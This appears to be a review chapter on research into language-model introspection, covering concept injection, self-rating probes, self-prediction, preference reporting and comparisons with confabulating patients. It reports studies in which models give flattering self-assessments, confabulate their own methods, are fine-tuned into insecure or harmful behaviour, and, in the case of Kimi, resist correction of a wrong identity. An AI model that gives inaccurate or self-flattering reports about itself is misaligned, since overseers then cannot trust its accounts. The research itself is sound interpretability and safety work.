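*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two requirements for introspection beyond accurate reports. The first is privileged access, meaning that nobody could work out the right answer from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own internal representations instead of just using them.

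Researchers later re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues to test for privileged access. In the original experiment, Ji-An's team sorted short descriptions of everyday behaviour into two groups according to a model's activations. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, which seemed to show that it could read its own activations.

Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the numbers that represent the words before the model's layers process them. It matched or beat the model without access to the activations that defined the groups. When the researchers used labels that depended on the activations but were unrelated to the text's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label. The model had probably been sorting the descriptions by their meaning.

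They found the same problem in a test of whether models can report a conflict between what they have learned and what the prompt states. For example, a model has learned that Paris is the capital of France, but the prompt states that it is Rome. A classifier that received only the words "France" and "Rome" predicted the labels, which were supposed to describe the model's internal state, at least as well as the model did.

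Training can produce the same kind of shortcut. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report the activity of single components, such as an artificial neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text, but when the researchers changed the neuron's value while the model ran, the report often did not change to match. The model had learned to predict the neuron's value from other signals that usually accompany it.

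Such reports are accurate but not grounded, like a correct name that a model has memorised. Tang and colleagues largely solved this problem by including altered values in training, which also made the reports more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. The models still couldn't report on neurons or layers that the training had not covered.

### Unusual input or altered activations

Concept injection passes the test of privileged access because nothing in the prompt reveals the injection. But Lindsey's trials were either normal or injected, so the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" were either both true or both false in every trial. His results therefore can't show which of the two the model's answer depended on.

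Singh and colleagues separated the two by adding "gaslight" prompts. One told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This may put the model in an unusual state, but nobody edits its activations directly.

Singh and colleagues report that four open models often mistook gaslight prompts for injections. The clearest results came from Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B. Both first reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with very few false alarms and a fair number of correct detections, but they also reported injections after gaslight prompts. When the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama mostly continued to choose "injection", and Qwen mostly chose "no intervention".

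This is good evidence that these models don't detect interventions as such, but they may still detect something about themselves. A model that has just read that it is obsessed with bread may really be in an unusual state and be wrong only about the cause. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) defend this view in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the report is grounded, internal and not a direct translation of the change into words.

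Singh and colleagues reply that a very simple program could produce such reports by printing "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate and grounded, but few people would say that the program monitors its own states. Counting right and wrong answers cannot distinguish this program from real self-monitoring, so they call for evidence about the mechanism behind the reports.

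### Asking a model to rate its state

Injections don't happen in normal use. To learn about a model's ordinary states, developers often ask it to give a number for how confident or content it is, for example. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested such ratings in eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

The researchers looked at four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. For each, they built a probe, which measures how far the model's activations lie in a direction that separates, for example, happy text from sad text. Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, the researchers asked the model for a rating from 0 to 9, then removed the question and continued the conversation as if they had never asked.

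| Comparison | Before the question | After the question |
|---|---|---|
| Average link between rating and probe, across the four states | 0.02 to 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.33 |
| Variation in ratings that the probe explained, where the link was clear | 2.0% | 13.6% |

The first row gives the change in the rating, in standard deviations, for each standard deviation of change in the probe. The ratings were only weakly related to the state before the question, which is the state a questioner would want to know about. They were more closely related to the state after the question. The question had changed that state, moving the probe reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in a conversation that continued without it. A question about the length of the last reply moved the reading just as far, so the emotional subject didn't cause the change.

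The ratings had some internal basis. When Martorell and Bianchi altered the activations along the probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely linked to the probe for its own state than to the probes for the other three states in only 9 of the 32, and chance would produce about 8. A finer comparison showed a slightly stronger link to the matching probe. The models' self-ratings were also almost as closely related to their ratings of the user as to their ratings of "the assistant".

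The probes may measure the emotional tone of a reply more than a separate internal state. The reading taken after the question may also partly reflect the rating the model is about to give, which would make the link between the two look stronger than it is. Even if both problems are real, the ratings are a poor measure of the model's state during the previous reply, because they barely follow that reply's tone. Larger models did no better, although the largest had 27 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

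### The path from an injection to a "yes"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, looked for the mechanism behind Lindsey's main result. Working mostly with Gemma 3 27B, they injected 500 concepts into a layer somewhat past the middle of the model and then traced what happened in later layers.

1. The injection activates many features that the researchers call evidence carriers. Each responds to certain kinds of change, and there are hundreds of thousands of them. Some relate to the concept, such as geological terms for "granite", while others are general.
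2. Together, the evidence carriers suppress a smaller group of "gate" features in later layers. Gate features are most active when there is no injection, and they favour the answer "No".
3. With the gates suppressed, the model can answer "yes".

The gates resemble the default "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which a familiar name suppresses.

Macar and colleagues tested the mechanism by changing parts of it. When they returned the main gate features to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' values from injected trials into trials without an injection, the model reported an injection up to 25 percent of the time. Returning the gates to normal had less effect on how well the model named the concept when the researchers had already written "Yes" for it. This supports Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion that detection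 and identification are largely separate.

For 23 percent of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model reported an injection both when the researchers injected the difference between the two concepts and when they injected its exact opposite. A single direction in the activations that favours "yes" can't explain all of these reports, because the opposite direction should favour "no".

The mechanism appears to develop in post-training. A version of Gemma that had only been pretrained reported an injection equally often whether or not there was one. In OLMo, whose developers publish the model at several stages of training, reliable detection first appeared after preference training. Preference training shows the model a better and a worse reply to the same request and makes the better one relatively more likely. Training on the better replies alone did not produce reliable detection.

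Post-training also seems to hide part of the ability, perhaps because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests, it detected far more injections. If half of all trials contain an injection, $d$ is the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance that there was an injection after each answer is

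$$P(\text{injection} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{d}{d+f} \qquad P(\text{injection} \mid \text{no}) = \frac{1-d}{(1-d)+(1-f)}$$

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Detection rate | False alarms | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance of an injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | about 40% | 42.3% | 49% | 51% |
| Chat version | 10.8% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| Chat version with the refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

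A "yes" from the chat version is strong evidence of an injection, but the model misses so many injections that a "no" is almost no evidence against one. At about twice the injection strength, it detected roughly 39 percent of injections, so a "no" would still leave a 38 percent chance that there had been one.

### Locating the change

Zou and colleagues showed a model ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected word or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of its reply, so the model couldn't use its own reply as a clue.

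Qwen3 4B located the injection 54 percent of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 44 percent and Gemma 3 12B 66 percent, averaged over six sets of labels. Guessing among the ten words would be right 10 percent of the time. The researchers had kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials, so these rates are for favourable cases. The models were less reliable when there was no injection. Llama correctly answered "none" on only 63 percent of those trials.

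In each model, 32 attention heads in the middle layers, about 3 to 4 percent of the total, affected whether the model reported a position. The researchers call these gate heads, but unlike Macar and colleagues' gate features, they can promote a report as well as prevent one. One or two router heads in a later layer affected which position the model gave.

To separate the two roles, Zou and colleagues inserted outputs from two trials into a third that had no injection. The gate heads' outputs came from a trial with an injection at one word, and the router heads' from a trial with an injection at another. The models named the router heads' word in 38 to 40 percent of cases and the gate heads' word in 3 to 5 percent. When the researchers set the gate heads to their normal values during an injection, the models reported far fewer positions, even if the router heads still supplied the location.

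The models could often locate the change, not just detect that something was wrong. But locating it may not be very demanding. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe to identify which of nine sentences had received an injection, using the activations at the point where the model answers.

| Stage of training of OLMo 3 32B | Probe correct | Model correct |
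|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished pretrained model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Before training, when the network's weights were still random, the probe was already right 37 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent by chance. An injection evidently leaves a trace that spreads through the network whether or not the model has learned anything. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can locate an injection without any general ability to inspect its computations, because it only has to learn to use information that is easy to find.

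Their result also qualifies the claim that introspection begins in post-training. The pretrained OLMo model located injections well at a favourable layer and strength, but its accuracy fell to 38 percent at a different layer. Pretraining may be enough for a model to locate a change when the question assumes there was one, but preference training seems necessary for it to say reliably whether a change occurred at all.

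### What remains of the claim to introspection

The claim that some models can detect certain changes in their own activations has held up well. The prompt was the same with and without an injection, so a reader could not have told from the prompt whether there was one. Macar's and Zou's teams also changed their models' reports by altering specific parts of the mechanism. These reports are grounded and internal in Lindsey's sense, but it is still unclear whether they also involve a metacognitive representation. The path through evidence carriers and gates is more complicated than Singh and colleagues' imaginary program, but it could still be an elaborate detector of unusual activations. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether gaslight prompts suppress the same gates.

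Tests have given less support to stronger claims. The large open models usually couldn't say what the injected concept was, and the models that Singh and colleagues tested couldn't tell an injection from a manipulative prompt. Whether Claude can tell them apart is unknown, because outsiders can't alter the activations of Anthropic's models to run the test. Newer models may also do better than Opus 4 and 4.1, which date from 2025.

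The idea that models can report whatever is going on inside them has the least support. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to a summary in MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), they argue that a model can report and reason with only a privileged set of its internal representations and cannot access most of its processing. Even a model that reports some states well, such as a preference it acquired in training, may have no access to others.

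The ability that has held up would also be of little use against a false name, because it responds to activations that don't fit the context. If training has taught Kimi to continue "I'm" with "Claude", the activations that lead to "Claude" are normal for Kimi, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would not detect them.

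## Whether a model can describe its own tendencies and methods

Concept injection tests whether a model can detect a brief change in its activations. People more often ask about lasting traits, such as how a model solves a kind of problem or how it usually behaves. A model can answer plausibly without any information about itself, because its training text describes how people add numbers and how AI assistants behave.

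### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and traced the features behind its answer, 95. They found two paths that run in parallel:

1. One path estimates the size of the result. Features for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60" activate a feature for "the sum is near 92".
2. The other path finds the last digit. Features for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activate a feature for "the sum ends in 5", much as a person recalls a memorised table.
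3. The two results combine. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens to get 9. Schools teach this method, but the circuit has no carrying step. The explanation is partly right, since one path does combine the 6 and the 9, but the tens digit comes from the estimate.

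The last-digit features also work outside arithmetic problems. In a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model used them to predict the publication year, 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 plus 9 with features for 9 plus 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the explanation is false because the model did not learn to add in the same way that it learned to explain addition. It learned to produce explanations like those in its training text, many of which mention carrying. The addition circuit developed because it made the model's predictions more accurate, and no text described it. This case fits well with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who explain their judgments with commonly accepted reasons.

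This is one example from one small model. The tracing method gave the researchers a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it can't show how often models misdescribe their methods.

### Predicting its own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) searched for facts about a model that it could report better than an outsider could. They asked models to predict some property of their own answers without giving the answers. For example, a model had to name the second character of the reply it would give if asked to continue "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct prediction was "u".

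Models were poor at describing their own tendencies until the researchers fine-tuned them, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of prompt rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent after it was trained on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first.

| Model whose answers were the target | Its own predictions | Another model's predictions |
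|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% correct | 31.8% correct (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% correct | 36.6% correct (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Both models had learned from the same record, so the target model seems to have had information that the record did not contain. More training did not close the gap, and the accuracy of GPT-4o's predictions of Llama levelled off at about 35 percent.

In a further test, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it responded to other prompts. Without further training in prediction, it predicted its new answers more accurately than its old ones (35.4 percent against 21.7 percent). Its predictions changed with its behaviour, so they were at least partly grounded in that behaviour.

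Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself by internally computing the answer it would give, then extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, which they can't compute in advance. When asked to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a reply, they did no better than if they had always guessed the most common result. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o, which had been trained to predict Llama, at predicting whether Llama would give up an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 percent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 percent.

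Self-simulation is a limited kind of self-knowledge. Singh and colleagues accept that it gives the model privileged access, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent anything about its own processing. It is also hard to reconcile with the stricter definition that Song and colleagues proposed in their study of temperature, which requires a model to beat any outside method that uses a similar amount of computation. Anyone with access to Llama can give it the prompt and read the second character, which takes about as much computation and is more reliable. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access.

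### Comparing a model with its near relatives

A model may predict its own behaviour better than another model does simply because the two models are very different. For example, Llama's general assumptions about how a language model would answer may fit Llama's behaviour better than GPT-4o's assumptions would. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, designed a test that accounts for this difference.

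They studied 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights, and gave them pairs of sentences in which only one was grammatical. For each pair, they measured a model's preference in two ways. The direct measure compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the sentences:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the other measure, $\Delta_{\text{asked}}$, they asked the model which sentence was better English and compared the probabilities of its two possible answers. If model $A$ has access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them better than they match those of a very similar model $B$:

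$$\text{corr}(\Delta_{\text{asked}}^{A}, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^{A}) > \text{corr}(\Delta_{\text{asked}}^{A}, \Delta_{\text{direct}}^{B})$$

The best comparisons came from versions of OLMo that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. A model that could introspect should still predict itself better than it predicts another of these nearly identical versions.

The researchers found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity would predict, and that match was weak, with correlations of at most 0.25. A second experiment, in which models chose the more likely next word, gave the same result, including for nonsense sentences and random strings of words that have no correct answer.

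The models did well on the grammar questions, so they had evidently processed the task correctly. The researchers' result shows that an advantage over a very different model is weak evidence of introspection. It doesn't refute Binder's result, because they could not test closed models and, unlike Binder's team, did not train their models to report on themselves.

The same issue affects two later studies with positive results. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained several models to describe what patterns in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B represent. They scored each description by how well it predicted where in a text the pattern would be active. On activations unlike those used in training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50 out of 100, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored 34 and Qwen3 8B scored 21. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier model of the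 same size, scored 49. Access to the right kind of activations helped, but a closely related model could use them almost as well as the model itself.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped other models predict its behaviour. Explanations by a model from a different family that had given the same answer helped less. The comparison excluded models from the same family, so it can't show whether their explanations would have helped just as much.

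### Habits that the training examples never described

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues tested whether models could describe a habit without being trained to describe themselves. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky decisions, none of which mentioned risk-taking as a trait. When the researchers asked a fine-tuned model to describe how it chose between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking".

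Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used open models to repeat this experiment and two others by Betley's team. In one of those two, they trained a model to write code with security flaws and then asked it whether its code was secure. In the other, they trained a model to play a game where it had to get someone to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring", without saying the word itself. They later asked it which word it wanted the user to say.

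The researchers trained only a very small adapter, a set of extra weights added to one layer, and kept the original weights fixed. They then tried replacing the adapter with a single fixed pattern added to the model's activations, much as in concept injection.

| Habit | Answers that correctly described it, with the adapter | With a single trained pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
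| Insecure code | 85% | 87% |
| Secret word "ring" | 66% | 66% |
| Secret word "spring" | 56% | 61% |

The patterns for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated. When the researchers used the pattern for one habit and asked about the other, the model gave the self-description they were looking for in only 10 to 22 percent of answers. The training had evidently not created a general ability to describe habits.

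Researchers disagree about what these results mean. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* treats them as evidence that models use privileged access to their internals. But a single pattern could make a model choose risky options and also make it more likely to produce the word "risky". The report would then have the right cause even though the model never detected its habit. Lindsey's thought experiment about a model that researchers stimulate to say "love" raises the same problem. Song and colleagues suggest another possibility, that the pretraining text already connected insecure code with statements by people who admit to writing it.

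Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested whether models' self-descriptions change back when their behaviour does. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data known to make models broadly harmful, then on data that reverses this. The harmful versions rated themselves as significantly more harmful than the original model and the corrected versions rated themselves. The ratings therefore followed the behaviour in both directions, but a model that has become more hostile in general might also describe itself in more hostile terms.

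Models' descriptions of their own tendencies and methods are unreliable. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) notes that models can only sometimes describe their learned habits unless developers train them to, and proposes such training.

### Reporting randomly assigned preferences

A word like "risky" is easy to guess. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave models preferences they could not guess from common sense. They invented 100 decision-makers who each made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats. They gave each character five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, such as ceiling height or floor area, so a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

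Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without ever stating how heavily the character weighed each attribute. They then asked each model to imagine being the character and report those weights. Each model answered in a separate conversation, so it could not work out the weights by rereading the choices.

| Correlation between reported weights and those behind the model's choices | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
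|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original model, before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after fine-tuning on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on correct reports about other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models' reports show that common sense was almost no help in estimating the weights. A correlation of 0.54 is only moderate and accounts for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights. Further training raised that share to about 55 percent. Plunkett and colleagues cite 0.80 as the highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights.

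The training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not assigned. For 100 new characters, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o mini. Common sense could explain part of this accuracy, because the models may use it both to choose a cereal for Jean Valjean and to report on that choice.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may also have taught the models the matching descriptions, which they could then recall like any other fact. The use of characters makes this more plausible, since a model could learn "Macbeth likes low ceilings" as a fact about Macbeth. Behaviour alone can't show whether a model is recalling a description or drawing on whatever produces its choices.

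### When reports become accurate

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked inside the model for that difference. They repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family. As before, each character has five weights, and the researchers score every option with a preference function:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

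Here $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, such as noise, and $p_i$ is the weight the character gives that attribute. The fraction puts each value on a scale from 0, the lowest possible, to 1, the highest. The character chooses the option with the higher total.

Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing a washing machine and weights noise at +80 and price at −100. Machine A is at 0.9 on noise and 0.5 on price, machine B is at 0.2 and 0.3, and they are otherwise identical. On these two attributes, A scores 72 − 50 = 22 and B scores 16 − 30 = −14, so Gregor takes A, the louder and more expensive machine.

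To measure the accuracy of a model's report, the researchers first estimate from its choices which weights it is really using. They then calculate the correlation between those weights and the ones it reports. An invented example shows how this separates an accurate report from a sensible guess:

| Attribute | Weight estimated from choices | Accurate report | Report based on common sense |
|---|---|---|---|
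| Noise | +80 | +70 | −60 |
| Price | −100 | −90 | −90 |
| Capacity | −40 | −30 | +50 |
| Energy use | +30 | +20 | −70 |
| Length of guarantee | +10 | 0 | +60 |
| **Correlation with choices** | | **above 0.99** | **0.01** |

Before any fine-tuning, all but the smallest model reported their preferences more accurately than chance, probably because common sense guided both their choices and their reports. When trained on random preferences, all the models learned to choose well, but only the largest, with 32 billion weights, went on to report its new preferences accurately. It did so without any training on reports.

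| Saved version of the 32-billion-weight model | Match between choices and assigned weights | Match between reports and choices |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Checkpoint 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The two versions make similar choices, so the large difference in their reports must come from how they store or use the preferences. When the researchers removed the adapter's layers step by step, the effects appeared five or six layers earlier in the later version, so the information about preferences had apparently moved towards the start of the network.

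Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the mechanism for putting preferences into words already existed, but could use the new preferences only once they were available in early enough layers. Information that first appears in a late layer can't influence an earlier one in the same step.

They tested this with a 14-billion-weight model that had not learned to report accurately. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers forced it to store the preferences in the early layers, and its reports became much more accurate. Training only the later layers did not have this effect, so the improvement didn't come simply from training fewer weights.

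### Identifying accurate reports without reading them

If accurate reports draw on the same representations as the choices, the same parts of the model should matter for both. Atkinson and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of small adapters. The two adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was built on the early checkpoint and the other on the later one. Adapters on both checkpoints led to good choices, but only those on the later checkpoint led to accurate reports.

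The researchers gradually turned each adapter on and estimated how much every part of it contributed to the output, once for choices and once for reports. They then measured the similarity between the two sets of contributions, where 1 would mean that the same parts contributed in the same proportions and 0 would mean that the sets were unrelated.

| | Accurate reporters | Inaccurate reporters |
|---|---|---|
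| Average similarity between choices and reports | 0.34 | 0.08 |
| Most important layer for choices | 38 | 49 |
| Most important layer for reports | 38 | 38 |

In the inaccurate reporters, the preferences affected choices most strongly 11 layers after the point where they affected reports most strongly. A further test supported the idea of shared parts. The researchers ranked an adapter's parts by their importance for one task, turned on only the top few, and tested the adapter on the other task. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

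This is the most direct evidence so far that a report about a preference can be based on whatever produces the behaviour. It would also explain Claude's account of addition, if the model uses its addition circuit to answer and learned explanations to describe its method. Atkinson and colleagues did not test arithmetic, so this explanation is still a guess.

The similarity measure cannot yet be used to detect lies, or even confabulation. Scores varied widely among models that reported accurately and overlapped with those of models that didn't, so a low score for a single model reveals little. A model might also be a "correct confabulator", the researchers' term for one that gives an accurate report through an unrelated mechanism.

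Another weakness of the design is that all the accurate adapters were built on one checkpoint and all the inaccurate ones on another, so some of the difference in similarity could come from other differences between the checkpoints. The researchers avoided this problem when they compared 100 characters within the early checkpoint. They found a correlation of only 0.20 between similarity and accuracy, which means similarity accounts for about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy.

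The experiments used small adapters and modeled preferences as a sum of five weighted attributes, which real preferences rarely are. The researchers tried only one other model family, Gemma 4. Its 31-billion-weight model could also learn to report accurately, and it stored its preferences early. But its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed inaccurate, rather than becoming accurate much later.

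### Tendencies that developers did not deliberately add

Users and developers usually want to know about tendencies that nobody added for an experiment, such as whether a model gives in to pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested 12 models on nine sets of such behaviours. For one set, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, with a separate rate for each school or university subject. They then asked the model to predict those rates for itself and for "capable AI agents in general".

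| What the model received | Correlation with its behaviour: predictions about itself | Predictions about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself gave no advantage. With the exact questions, other models' predictions about themselves had a correlation of 0.35 with the target model's behaviour, higher than that of the target model's own predictions. The other models' average measured behaviour had a higher correlation still, at 0.53.

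The models differed from one another, so each had tendencies of its own to recognise. On tests of whether agents follow a company's policy, up to about 97 percent of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable models in the study, were no better than smaller ones at recognising their own tendencies.

Asking a model about itself consistently made the answer more flattering. Models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

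These results are compatible with Plunkett's and Atkinson's, because those researchers trained one narrow set of preferences intensively, and even then accurate reports sometimes never appeared. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. This improved predictions of the recorded behaviour but did not carry over broadly to other behaviours. It also changed the behaviour itself, so the model's new self-description partly described the model as it was before the training.

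## Where the comparison with patients holds and where it fails

Patients and language models can both give false accounts of themselves fluently, but the causes may differ. In *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (2026), the psychiatry researchers de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues conclude that the similarity lies mainly in behaviour, since both fill gaps with something coherent but do so by fundamentally different mechanisms. If they are right, clinical research can suggest what to test in a model, but an explanation that fits patients may not fit models.

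### Errors that sound like true answers

Dalla Barba and La Corte quote two women answering a doctor who asked how their illnesses began. One said she had a sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor. The other said she woke with a strong headache, started vomiting and couldn't keep her eyes open. Both answers are plausible, but the first woman is 67, so a listener who knows her age can tell that her answer is false.

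"I'm Claude" is just as ordinary, and a reader needs outside information to know whether it is true. The probabilities a model assigns to its words don't help much either. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. Its tokens had an average probability of about 0.90 in correct answers and 0.86 in the rest, with heavy overlap. In its five most confident false answers, the average was about 0.95.

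In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found that methods that look for doubt in a model's wording were the worst at detecting confabulations. Methods that read the model's activations did better. The wording-based methods did poorly partly because the paper's definition of confabulation includes only errors about which the model never expresses doubt.

### Real material in the wrong place

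Most confabulations come from a patient's real habits. Similarly, when a language model gives the wrong name for itself, it usually gives the name of another real model. In Krishna and Jain's tests, models that named the wrong maker usually named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, whose assistants are among the best known.

But a patient can put a real event from her life in the wrong year. The retired psychiatrist who thought she had patients to see had once treated patients. Claude Opus 5 was never an earlier version of Claude, and Kimi K2.5 was never Claude, so neither was misdating something from its own past. They learned those names from text about other systems. De Boer and colleagues point out that language models have no memory of personal events. Some products save a list of facts between conversations, but the user controls it.

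Models also have no earlier healthy period to compare with. The patients in Triviño and colleagues' trial had all lived independently before their injuries, and Schnider's theory concerns a filter that once worked. A model gives a wrong name where training has had too little effect, not because an injury has removed something it had. Ferrando and colleagues came closer to creating an injury when they altered Gemma's weights and it stopped declining to answer questions about unknown people.

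### Losing track of the source

Triviño and colleagues also asked patients where each item they recalled had come from, such as whether they had seen or imagined it and whether the therapist had presented it. Before treatment, patients averaged 25.1 mistakes and 26.1 correct attributions. Afterwards, they averaged 12.2 mistakes and 38.0 correct attributions. Schnider adds that confabulating patients may later recall something they only talked about as if it had happened.

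Some small models also confused their own words with the user's in Ranjan and colleagues' word-pair experiments. It is less clear whether models recognise their own writing. Blandfort and Pawar cite two studies in which models did so more often than chance would predict, and one in which ten models consistently failed.

Models did better when the source was a document in their context. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) gave models misleading documents and checked the reasoning behind answers based on them. Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 claimed to know the false information independently of the document in about 4 to 6 percent of these answers. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 15.2 percent, or about 9 percent after a correction. In one case, a document wrongly placed The Hague in Douglas County, and Llama wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska.

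The comparison holds only in part. Models can often identify a source in their context, but they can't look up which training document taught them the name "Claude".

### Guessing where a patient might decline

Before treatment, the patients in Triviño and colleagues' study left nearly as many items unanswered as they answered with confabulations. Most confabulating patients also say "I don't know" when a question has no answer they could remember, although Kopelman's patient who thought it was 1976 often did not.

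Qwen3-1.7B, by contrast, seems to have declined when a question's wording suggested a recent event, not when it lacked the answer. Kazei's questions included 153 about obscure facts that were probably in the model's training data, such as who won the Oscar for best actor at the 1968 ceremony. It answered all of them and got about two thirds wrong. All 147 of its refusals were to questions about events after its training ended, and nearly all of those questions mentioned a year.

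Kazei then changed the model's activations just before it began to answer. Pushing them in one direction made most of its false answers open like a refusal, often with "As", but only about a third went on to decline. Supplying the opening words without changing the activations worked equally well. Pushing in the opposite direction turned most refusals into false answers but left correct answers intact. In this model, the direction controlled how an answer began, not the information stored in the model.

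Explicitly inviting models to admit ignorance can also greatly reduce confabulation. Kim and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B each question in several ways. Of the questions the models first got wrong, 36 percent counted as confabulations. The share fell to 4 percent when they added a version with the instruction "If uncertain, say: I don't know". This drop overstates the effect on any single answer, because one "I don't know" to any version was enough to reclassify a question.

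Triviño's therapists gave patients much the same advice along with proof of the patients' own errors, so the trial can't show what effect the advice alone would have had.

### How models react to correction

Patients often resist correction, and some defend one falsehood with another. Henry, a patient described in *Stranger than Fiction*, did this when he said his children were adopted.

In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, the tester asked some models how they knew who they were and what they would say if told their official name. Kimi K2 Thinking defended its wrong identity much as Henry defended his marriage. It wrote, "My identity isn't a belief I hold that could be changed by persuasion," and described its identity as a property of its weights, training data and architecture. Those belong to a model made by Moonshot, so they contradict the identity it was defending.

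Qwen3.5 Plus, by contrast, accepted its official name at once, and Kimi K2.5 reacted differently in two runs. There are too few replies to tell how often any of the models resists correction, but they show that a model that gives a wrong name doesn't always resist.

Even an immediate correction doesn't last beyond the conversation, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The next person to ask Qwen3.5 Plus who it is may get the wrong name again. Treated patients seem to have retained some benefit. Three whom Triviño's team retested after three months averaged 14.7 confabulations, compared with about 30 for the whole treatment group at the start.

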